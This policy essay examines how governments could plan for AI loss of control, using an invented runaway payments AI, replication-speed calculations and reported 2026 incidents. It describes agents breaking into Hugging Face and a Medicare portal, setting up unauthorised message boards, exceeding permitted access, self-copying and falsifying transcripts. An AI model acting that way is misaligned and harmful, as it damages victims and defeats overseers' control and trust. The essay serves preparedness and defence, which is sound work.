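FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for state and local planners, applies the same reasoning to terrorism, which it calls "a motivation rather than a mode of attack". Firefighters and paramedics respond to a deliberate release of chemicals much as they would to an accidental spill. By the same logic, loss of control is one more cause of familiar emergencies, and planners can focus on its effects.

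Governments also can't list every threat in advance, as Katharine Hammond argued at the Covid-19 Inquiry. Officials get more practice with a general system. In about a year, the UK government used its central crisis structures for storms, heatwaves, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and the evacuation of British nationals from a ship with hantavirus on board. Officials who use the same arrangements several times a year know how they work, but they might not open a special plan for AI until they needed it.

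A specific plan for AI loss of control could be out of date by the time it was needed. Part of Wasil and colleagues' 2024 proposal, for example, relied on a federal reporting rule that no longer exists. New models and new companies would cause similar problems. FEMA warns against long, overly detailed plans that responders don't use, and a plan describing how one generation of AI systems behaves could easily become one.

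### How general planning works

All-hazards planning, which the National Response Framework uses, starts with the tasks that different emergencies share. In FEMA's example, floods, wildfires and chemical releases can all force people to leave their homes. These hazards arrive at different speeds and affect areas of different sizes, but the general tasks of evacuating and sheltering people are the same. Officials therefore describe those tasks once, in a base plan, instead of repeating them for every hazard.

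Capabilities-based planning is a way of deciding what people, training and equipment a government needs. Planners imagine a wide range of emergencies, work out the tasks in each, and identify the abilities those tasks require. They compare these with the abilities they already have and spend a limited budget on the most important gaps. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher who defined the method for military planners, warned them against "fixation on particular enemies, particular wars, and particular assumptions about those wars", according to the 2011 Congressional Research Service report *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*.

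The United States once relied more heavily on scenarios. Under a 2003 directive from President George W. Bush, officials wrote 15 *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), beginning with a terrorist nuclear bomb. A federal team with 15 full-time planners and 38 on call began writing a separate plan for each, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

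In March 2011, President Barack Obama replaced Bush's directive with *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*, in which he ordered a "capabilities-based approach to preparedness" and a list of the core capabilities the country needed. Officials chose 32 across prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Planning, public warning and operational coordination applied to all five areas. The Congressional Research Service saw little sign that officials had made much use of the 15 scenarios in drawing up the list. In *Two Steps Backward*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Mayer and McNeill (2011) welcomed the emphasis on capabilities but objected that the administration had dismissed earlier guidance and plans.

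A list of capabilities can still have gaps, because planners usually derive it from the emergencies they have imagined. According to *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition*, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios were deliberate attacks, including a cyber attack on financial infrastructure. The others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. None was a technological accident, so planners using them had little reason to ask how to stop a machine that nobody was directing.

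The 2011 list kept some of this emphasis. Officials placed "forensics and attribution" only under prevention, which they defined as stopping terrorism. They kept the full risk assessment behind the list secret, and the Congressional Research Service thought the published findings were too broad to help much in choosing capabilities. A government that wants its general capabilities to work against a runaway AI system therefore has to include such a system in the scenarios it considers, even if it never writes a separate plan.

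The UK government prepares for "common consequences", such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause", and keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for any emergency. It still studies particular events to find out what those consequences would be. For the 2026 register, officials analysed a water failure further, found that it would affect other services much more seriously than they had expected, and raised its impact score to the maximum.

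### A runaway system that disrupts payments

Suppose a British payments company uses an AI system to check bank transfers for fraud. Staff tell the system to stop, but it copies itself to servers rented from two cloud companies and keeps blocking some transfers and repeating others. Shops can't take cards, and many people don't receive their wages. One of the rented servers is in a data centre that also holds a hospital's records.

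| Task | What existing plans offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people who can't buy food or medicine | Welfare support, stockpiles, charities | Little |
| Coordinating departments | A crisis centre and a system of lead departments | A lead department for AI |
| Warning the public | Emergency alerts and broadcasts | Advice suited to the incident |
| Restoring payment records | Backups and companies' own continuity plans | A way to stop the copies from corrupting the records again |
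| Confirming that no human directs the system | Investigations into human attackers | A method for showing that nobody is in charge |
| Reaching developers and data-centre operators | Contacts at banks and utilities | Contacts at AI and cloud companies who can act immediately |
| Switching off computers | Powers for fires and similar dangers | Clear authority, and the ability to isolate one customer |
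| Communicating securely | Backups for networks that fail | A channel that the system can't read |

General plans are strongest on welfare, coordination and warnings. Charities and local responders don't need to know why payment cards have stopped working to help people who have no money for food. In January 2026 the UK government sent two storm alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, and it could use the same technology to tell people which payment methods still worked.

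Some of the recovery work would be familiar. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, compares a power cut caused by AI with one caused by a thunderstorm. After the storm, crews remove fallen trees and repair the lines. After the AI incident, responders may have to shut down the system that is overloading the grid, then clear "information debris" from the power company's computers. The payments company could restore its records from backups, but copies of the AI might damage the records again if they still had access.

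Investigators would have much less experience confirming that no human directs the system, because they normally look for evidence of a culprit, not proof that there isn't one. They could check who pays for the servers and whether anyone is sending instructions to the copies. But these checks could miss a person who gave the system its instructions weeks earlier and then left it alone.

Responders could make more progress by asking whether anyone can call the system off. If somebody can, the police should look for that person. If nobody can, an arrest won't restore payments, and responders have to concentrate on the servers. They would still need to know whether a foreign government was involved, because the answer would change how they dealt with other countries, as in RAND's exercises.

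Officials dealing with the servers would need help from the developer, which understands the model, and from the two cloud companies, whose staff can suspend accounts. In a power cut, by contrast, they know which company runs the network. Grundy and Sadler point out in Open Forum that most AI developers, data-centre operators and AI safety experts don't know Australia's emergency system, and the same may well be true in other countries.

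Someone would also need the authority to order a shutdown. Jackson observes that responders may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but he expects the decision to be much more complicated if officials only suspect that a data centre is the source of a disruptive AI agent. Picking out one customer's misbehaving AI may be just as hard, because a data centre runs many customers' programs at once. Jackson thinks that unless operators have prepared, it could be impossible to work out in time what to switch off. In the payments example, officials could close the whole data centre, but that would also cut off the hospital's records.

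General emergency plans include backups, such as radio, for networks that fail. But if an AI system were out of control, phones and email might work normally while the system read the messages and learned which servers responders planned to disconnect. Teams that deal with human hackers face the same danger, so governments could borrow their methods but would have to extend them to cloud companies, banks and hospitals.

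General plans mostly reduce the harm done each day, while the missing tasks affect how many days the harm continues. Suppose, using invented figures, that the disruption costs £200 million a day and lasts 20 days, or £4 billion in total. If general preparation halves the daily cost, the total falls to £2 billion. If responders also halve the duration, it falls to £1 billion. But if the payments company could end the incident by itself in two days, general preparation would reduce the total to £200 million, and halving the duration would save only another £100 million.

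In many emergencies, the cause ends on its own, as a storm does, or people other than emergency officials stop it. In a long power cut, engineers restore the supply while local officials deal with the effects, so FEMA leaves the restoration of electricity out of its outline for a power-outage annex. If an AI system escapes onto other companies' servers, no organisation has a comparable duty to stop it.

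### A short annex

An annex could assign that duty without replacing the general plan. Obama's 2011 directive allowed for this by ordering basic plans for all hazards, with annexes for any "unique requirements for particular threats or scenarios", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. FEMA suggests 19 annexes for particular hazards, from droughts to dam failures, and invites governments to add annexes for other hazards they identify in their own analysis, such as an invasive species.

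FEMA's reasons for some of these annexes also apply to AI. FEMA gives pandemics their own annex, apart from other biological incidents, because they spread more widely, last longer and disrupt supply chains. It also recommends a terrorism annex, even though the general plan should already cover firefighting and medical care. That annex is for what is particular to terrorism, which FEMA distinguishes from an accident by the need for investigation, attribution and protection from further attacks. Planners near nuclear power stations must meet special federal requirements for radiological incidents.

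The UK government describes its Resilience Action Plan as an all-hazards plan, but it also has a separate Biological Security Strategy because biological risks are important, as Covid-19 showed.

FEMA's outline of what a hazard annex should contain would suit loss of control fairly well:

| Part of FEMA's outline | Possible content for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Assessment and control of the hazard | Who decides whether anyone can call the system off, and who can order a shutdown |
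| Prevention and infrastructure protection | Which services to disconnect first, and how long each can manage alone |
| Public warnings | Channels that don't depend on the affected networks |
| Protective actions | When hospitals, banks and other services should switch to manual working |
| Short-term stabilisation | How cloud companies suspend accounts at the same time |
| Recovery | Who approves reconnection, and after which checks |

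Such an annex might need only a few pages. Officials would have to check its names and phone numbers every few months, but responsibilities and legal powers change more slowly, so most of the annex would stay current even as AI systems changed.

A government could instead put these steps in its cyber plan. FEMA describes "branching", in which a plan contains options for a few important contingencies, such as a hurricane that turns inland. A cyber plan could have a branch for software that nobody controls. This would suit the payments example, which responders would probably treat as a cyber attack at first. It would work less well for a model that had rented its servers through a valid account without breaking into anything. FEMA's outline for a cyber annex covers intentional events and mentions accidents only in a note, so planners would also have to widen its scope.

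Australia faces this choice now. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, according to Grundy and Sadler in Open Forum. The AI crisis plan they propose is close to the annex model, because it would use the framework's coordination meetings, business forums and exercise programme.

An annex can't supply missing legal powers or engineers who know how to trace copies of a model. But if planners writing one found that nobody had the authority to order a company to disconnect its servers, they would at least know to ask parliament for that power.

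### Jackson's case for resilience

Jackson argues that resilience, the ability to withstand AI incidents and recover from them, should be part of national AI strategy. He expects such incidents to become routine and draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and most serious when the parts are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to infrastructure that may already fit this description.

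Jackson would therefore judge an AI strategy by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He finds that the American and Chinese strategies both include work on AI risk but don't treat that work as a source of national advantage. He thinks they should, because a country that develops advanced AI first could fall behind one that adopts it later and suffers less damage.

In Jackson's illustration, the later country's costs are only 5% lower. Suppose AI brings the leading country $100 billion in benefits and $95 billion in costs each year, and a rival starts three years later with the same benefits but 5% lower costs. The leader gains $5 billion a year and the rival $9.75 billion, so the rival's total overtakes the leader's about six years after the leader began. If the leader's costs were only $10 billion a year, the rival would need more than 500 years to catch up.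 The argument is much stronger if AI incidents become very expensive, and Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when costs are small.

He suggests measures for everyone from individuals to national governments. A person could keep some money in an account that no AI agent can use. Companies could limit how fast their agents act, so that a mistaken order for one part doesn't become thousands of orders. Infrastructure operators could keep manual procedures, and local emergency managers could find out where companies in their area use AI.

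Most of these measures work regardless of who or what caused the incident, which is a considerable advantage when nobody yet knows who is responsible. But manual fallbacks cost money to maintain, and companies often adopt AI to avoid that expense. A company may also hesitate to protect itself if failures at other companies could still disrupt it. Jackson takes this second problem from research on infrastructure after the 2001 attacks, which recommended that businesses cooperate on protection.

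Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, but he doesn't advise governments to ignore them. He thinks measures introduced after smaller incidents could still help in extreme ones. His argument is most convincing for incidents that end. Cash and paper records might keep shops open for a few weeks, but they wouldn't remove copies of the AI from cloud companies' servers. He wants local governments not only to cope with incidents but also to check their legal authority beforehand, prepare with local AI companies, and include the new features of AI incidents in their plans and exercises. Much of this work would belong in an annex.

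### Facts and priorities

The dispute between general and special planning is partly about facts. If cyber teams could stop a runaway system with the methods they use against hackers, an annex would add little beyond a list of contacts. Its value also depends on whether current law lets an official order a data centre to disconnect a customer, and whether the operator could do so without cutting off everyone else. Governments can investigate these questions now, for example by asking operators to practise isolating a harmless test program. They would find it harder to learn how long a runaway system would keep disrupting services, although the payments example shows how much an annex's value depends on the answer.

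Officials who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about how to spend their time and money. One might prefer backup communications, which would also help in floods and storms, while another might put planning for loss of control first because the worst cases could do far more damage than a flood. Their choice depends on how much weight they give to unlikely but severe harm, and on what other work they would have to drop.

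The annex is a small part of that choice, since a few planners could probably write one in several months. It would cost much more to keep engineers trained to trace copies of a model and to redesign data centres so that operators can isolate one customer. Davis's method requires planners to compare such capabilities with others they could buy for the same money. The ability to isolate one customer should compare well, because operators could also use it against human hackers.

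## How quickly would a government have to act?

If an AI system could double its copies every few hours, officials might have less than a day to stop it easily. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, however, most of the delay came before the people who could respond learned what had happened, which took days in one case and months in the other.

### The argument for speed

Software can copy itself and act faster than officials can arrange a meeting, and an AI system is easier to stop while it has few copies. Officials should therefore decide before an incident what they would do and who may order it, because deciding during one would use up the time when the system is easiest to stop. Even a well-prepared committee would be too late in the cases Gruetzemacher describes, where AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene.

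An invented example shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose one copy of a system escapes and the number of copies doubles every six hours. A government that acts after 12 hours faces 4 copies, and one that acts after 72 hours faces 4,096. Officials might deal with 4 copies by calling two cloud companies, but with 4,096 they might have to consider closing whole networks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

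| Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours | Copies after 72 hours | Increase caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4 | 4,096 | 1,024 times |
| 12 hours | 2 | 64 | 32 times |
| 24 hours | 1.4 | 8 | 5.7 times |
| 72 hours | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |

The fractions are averages. Officials who don't know the doubling time can't tell whether another 60 hours of discussion would be disastrous or fairly harmless.

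### What would slow the copies down

Growth like this can't continue for long. If copies doubled every six hours for nine days, there would be about 69 billion of them, or roughly eight for every person alive.

The first limit is computing power. If the system could reach only 200 computers powerful enough to run it, it would fill them in about 46 hours. A government that acted after 72 hours would then face no more copies than one that acted after 48, though the system could use the extra day to do damage.

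Running copies of an AI system also costs money. At a hypothetical price of $50 an hour per copy, 4,096 copies would cost about $205,000 an hour. The system would have to earn or steal that money, and cloud companies would probably investigate an unpaid bill of that size.

Many copies are also harder to hide than a few. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one is about 4% with 4 copies, 47% with 64, and almost 100% with 4,096. Finding one copy would start the response, even though it wouldn't reveal where the others were.

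A system skilled enough to stay hidden might therefore copy itself slowly and use few computers. That would give officials more time to decide what to do but make the system harder for investigators to find.

Once they start, responders also have to keep removing copies faster than the remaining ones multiply. If they remove half the copies every six hours and the rest double in that time, the total stays the same. A government that acts early but with too few engineers could therefore still fail.

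### Evidence on replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. *RepliBench*, which introduced the tests, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, installing the model on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models, which could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

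Models have since improved quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

Success on separate tests doesn't show that a model can do the whole job, as AISI cautions. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. But with ten tries, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt alerted someone.

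These results predate the models of 2026. Live in the Future (2026), a website, reports an 81% success rate in self-replication tests by the research group Palisade in May 2026, but the targets were weakly defended. This secondhand figure can't be compared with AISI's, and it doesn't show how fast a model could spread across well-defended computers.

AI agents can organise themselves within hours. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up an unauthorised message board, even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message, on the evening of 8 July.

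About 1,200 agents had taken part by the end of 13 July, fewer than the 2,500 that another fifty-fold increase would have produced within a day. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents came from OpenAI's tests, which launched more on 10 and 11 July, and activity declined after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. The incident is therefore evidence of fast coordination, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a model could copy itself to other people's computers, because the numbers grew through OpenAI launching agents and agents finding the board.

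### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity linked to a test of the models' hacking abilities. The staff on call investigated and advised that the test could continue.

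On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline that day and made repairs. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they went from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of the company's computers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, includes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or more than two a minute on average. A team of people could not have reviewed each action before the next one happened.

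Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who was responsible. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and still did not know which AI model the agents had used.

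OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's network. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Someone comparing the two companies' records might have made the connection sooner.

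OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to decide to act. It stopped the tests and began removing the agents' access on 19 and 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of experimental models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. A government would probably need longer to find copies on computers it did not own.

The dates of OpenAI's warnings and decisions come mainly from OpenAI itself. METR's researchers spent six days at the company, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. In the report, OpenAI acknowledges mistakes and says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

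### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

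OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The agency took the portal offline at 6 pm that day.

The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. A ministerial adviser had asked that afternoon whether the agency had contacted the institute. The agency had not, because its security team had focused on confirming and fixing the problem. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*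 (2026).

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations, but had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

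### Where the time went

The delays in the two incidents were different:

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the attack to OpenAI's alert or record of it | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| From then until the victim secured its system | None: it had already ended the attack | 5½ days |

In the Medicare case, the portal closed 88 days after the breach, but the government did not receive the email until about day 83. If someone had read the email as soon as it arrived and ministers had immediately decided to close the portal, it would have closed less than a week sooner. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent kept its access, so the extra days left a weakness open to others but probably did not give this agent more time.

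In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack quickly, but OpenAI took much longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. The agents were still active on 19 July, when they gained control of more of OpenAI's own network. A government could have helped by comparing evidence from the two companies, but it could hardly have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents before anyone knew they were OpenAI's.

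The same pattern appeared in AISI's own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, including by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the tests within an hour. By then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

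These cases suggest that governments should first improve how they notice incidents, trace them and pass on warnings. That would be expensive. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching old records for more incidents. Investigators also can't always rely on records, since METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

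Three incidents are too few to show how a future emergency would unfold, and none involved an AI system copying itself from country to country. Faster decisions would also matter more once detection improved. If a developer noticed an escape within an hour and told the government immediately, a 12-hour wait for ministers to meet would become the longest delay.

### Plans, delegated authority and automatic triggers

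Officials lose time working out whom to call and what evidence to request, making the decision, and finding someone with the power to carry it out. A government could remove each delay in a different way, and a pre-written plan removes only the first. With a plan, for example, Services Australia could have known to contact the AI Safety Institute on the first day.

Pre-delegated authority lets a named official take certain measures without first asking a minister. For example, a duty officer might be able to order a cloud company to suspend an account if a model's developer confirmed that the model had escaped and was using that account. The officer would still judge whether the evidence was good enough. AISI's staff didn't need such an order because they controlled the computers running the tests.

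An automatic trigger goes further by putting a measure into effect when a specified condition occurs, without a new decision. For example, a cloud company's software might block an account from renting more computers if it detected a model copying itself. A trigger would be the only one of the three fast enough for an incident that outpaced human decisions, but its effectiveness would depend on how well the condition identified real incidents.

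OpenAI's new rules fall between delegated authority and an automatic trigger. If staff who receive a severe alert can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond. The 30-minute rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. The staff on call on 27 June did not need a faster meeting or more authority, because they already knew about the activity and could have recommended stopping the test.

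Even so, a pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack two weeks later. OpenAI paused its cyber tests after the more serious discovery of 5 July and resumed them two days later without understanding how important the agents' communication was. Any rule for stopping quickly therefore needs a second rule for when it is safe to restart. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

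Similar rules could require developers to warn victims within 24 hours of recording a breach. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have heard about the portal at least four weeks earlier. The developer could keep the first message short and note which facts were still uncertain, but would need to send it to an office where someone was on duty to read it.

### The cost of false alarms

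The main objection to acting quickly is that officials would have worse evidence and make more mistakes. They could close a data centre over a harmless fault and disrupt hospitals and banks. If mistaken closures were common, operators might begin to ignore closure orders. An attacker could also trigger the government's automatic safeguards to cut off a service.

A warning that justifies a small measure can be far too weak to justify a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real escape happens once in ten years and a false alarm once a month, so that officials face 120 false alarms for each real escape. If they closed a data centre every time, at a cost of £100 million, the false alarms would cost £12 billion. If they only suspended one customer's account for six hours, at a cost of £50,000, the false alarms would cost £6 million. If early action in the real case saved £1 billion,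 the suspensions would be well worth the cost, but the closures would not.

One reply to the objection is therefore to begin with easily reversible steps. A cloud company could stop an account from renting more computers while leaving its existing ones running, or disconnect a suspect machine and preserve its data. Either step would slow the spread while investigators checked the evidence. Gruetzemacher thinks that governments could introduce his automatic circuit breakers now, with fairly little political difficulty, whereas his escalating measures would first need a system for authorising them at the national security level.

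Some small steps have effects that can't be reversed. A patient who missed urgent treatment during a six-hour suspension might not recover, so responders would need to find out in advance which accounts essential services depend on.

Another reply is to limit how long an order lasts. A duty officer's order might expire after 24 hours unless a more senior official reviewed the evidence and renewed it. If the law allowed such orders, the officer could act on incomplete information without leaving a mistaken order in force indefinitely.

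A deadline could also end a justified order too soon. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to link the attack to its own agents, and according to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Officials reviewing a 24-hour order would have to decide whether to renew it before they had a complete explanation. They could ask narrower questions, such as whether the system was still active and whether the restriction was working, and renew the order for another short period if the answers justified it.

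## How did governments come to plan for asteroid impacts and severe space weather?

Governments have written and rehearsed plans for asteroid impacts and severe solar storms, although neither has caused a modern catastrophe. Scientists knew about both dangers for decades before governments planned for them, and several of the main steps followed a small, distant or even unrelated event. There have been small incidents of AI loss of control too, but nobody can calculate how likely a large one is, and a capable AI system might react to a government's plan.

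### From counting asteroids to planning for an impact

In the 1980s, scientists proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck Earth 66 million years ago and killed off most of the dinosaurs. The theory made the danger clear, but governments were slower to act. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), a White House document, includes a history of what followed.

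In 1989 an asteroid less than a kilometre wide narrowly missed Earth. NASA responded with a 1992 report recommending that astronomers find 90% of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) that are at least one kilometre across. Two years later, the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, which raised public awareness of impacts and encouraged Congress to authorise the search. NASA began searching in 1998 and reached the 90% goal by 2011.

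A 2005 law set a harder target by giving NASA 15 years to find 90% of potentially hazardous objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region. By 2023, after the deadline had passed, astronomers had found only about 42% of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth objects of that size.

The US government began to plan for more than detection in 2010, when the White House science office set out what agencies should do if astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth. In February 2013 an undetected asteroid the size of a house exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,600 people. By 2014 the United Nations had endorsed the International Asteroid Warning Network, which issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where space agencies discuss how to deflect or break up an asteroid. NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office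 in 2016, and the US government published its first comprehensive strategy for asteroid impacts in 2018.

NASA had recommended the search before comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and the White House had begun planning more than two years before the Chelyabinsk explosion. The two events probably made it easier to win support for proposals that experts had already written.

Agencies also hold exercises under the US strategy. In one held by NASA and FEMA, most participants concluded that NASA's procedure for notifying the rest of the government worked. Cohen (2024) notes in *SWx TTX @ APL* that the report on the fourth interagency exercise, held in 2022, helped define future investments.

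Later in 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Nobody had shifted an asteroid before. Dimorphos posed no threat, so NASA could try the method without an emergency. In 2023 Lindley Johnson, then NASA's planetary defense officer, called an impact the only natural disaster that humanity has the technology "to completely prevent", according to Universe Today's *Here's How NASA is Planning to Protect Earth From Asteroids and Comets*. His claim was optimistic, because NASA had tested the method only once, on an asteroid that astronomers had found well in advance.

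### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The warning system had its first real test in January 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the case from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails.

| Date | Chance of impact in December 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A telescope in Chile found the asteroid |
| 31 December | Still low | NASA's planetary defense office learned that it had reached level 1 on the Torino scale |
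| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The office told NASA's planetary science director the next day |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notified its leaders, FEMA, the Space Force, the State Department and the White House |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The warning network notified the UN's space office and the space agencies' planning group |
| 30 January | Above 1% | The UN office notified member states |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
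| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations moved the likely path away from Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The network and NASA gave the all-clear |

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it could do. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and only one other had reached that level or higher in the previous 25 years.

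The estimated chance of an impact rose because new observations narrowed the range of possible paths and Earth was still within it, not because the asteroid had changed course. In a simplified example, the asteroid could pass at any point on a line 1.27 million kilometres long, and Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of that line, so the chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations may then shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, and the chance falls almost to zero. In mid-January an orbit specialist in NASA's asteroid-tracking team calculated a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%, so officials had time to prepare.

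#### Thresholds and discretion

The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) was the network's first notice of a possible impact outside an exercise. The network issues these notices when an object over about 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The notice gave the asteroid's likely size as 40–90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact. It also stated when governments could expect better information.

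If the estimates are accurate, an asteroid that has just crossed the 1% threshold will miss Earth about 99 times in 100. Governments can tolerate so many false alarms because they have to do little after a notice while astronomers keep observing. The International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) sets the threshold for planning on the ground, which could include evacuation, at 10%.

Under their own guideline, space agencies may start planning a mission when an object over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared to meet these criteria, but on 5 February the agencies decided that specific recommendations would be premature. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, and the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting. An automatic trigger would have started mission planning unnecessarily. But if the probability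 had kept rising, the agencies would have had a serious gap in their preparations. A later analysis found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 to examine the asteroid before its next close approach in 2028, but nobody could have prepared one so quickly.

#### What the plan changed

The asteroid case shows how quickly a warning can reach governments when officials have agreed beforehand who should receive it. UN member states heard three days after the estimated chance of impact crossed 1%. In the Medicare breach, the Australian prime minister's office was notified nine days after OpenAI's email. The asteroid would have missed Earth without any plan, so the case doesn't show that planning prevented a disaster.

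The written procedure also worked under difficult conditions. A new US administration had taken office eight days before NASA sent its first formal notices, so NASA had to find the right people to contact. Wildfires in California had shut down the servers of the laboratory that tracks asteroids for NASA, and a specialist kept calculating the orbit from his home in Idaho.

The first week went less well. A radar in California might have been able to measure the asteroid until about 29 December, but its operators did not know that the asteroid mattered. An accurate measurement could have ruled out an impact before anyone needed to alert governments, though Borzych thinks the radar was unlikely to succeed in so little time. NASA has since tried sending automatic alerts to more groups of astronomers.

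### Severe space weather

Unlike asteroid planners, solar storm planners had evidence of damage to infrastructure. In 1859 a solar storm known as the Carrington event disrupted telegraphs in Europe and North America. In March 1989 a weaker storm left about six million people in Quebec without electricity for around nine hours.

Hapgood (2011), in *Towards a scientific understanding of the risk from extreme space weather*, explains that earlier solar storms did little economic harm because the main technologies of the time were not sensitive to them. Countries now depend on electricity grids, satellites and aircraft, so a storm of the same strength could do much more damage. Planners can therefore use the Carrington event to estimate how strong a storm can be, but it is little help in estimating what such a storm would cost today.

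*Development of space weather reasonable worst-case scenarios*, by Hapgood, Angling and colleagues, traces British work on severe space weather to April 2010, 21 years after the Quebec blackout. The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted that month and disrupted society. The government then reviewed other natural hazards and identified severe space weather as one of them.

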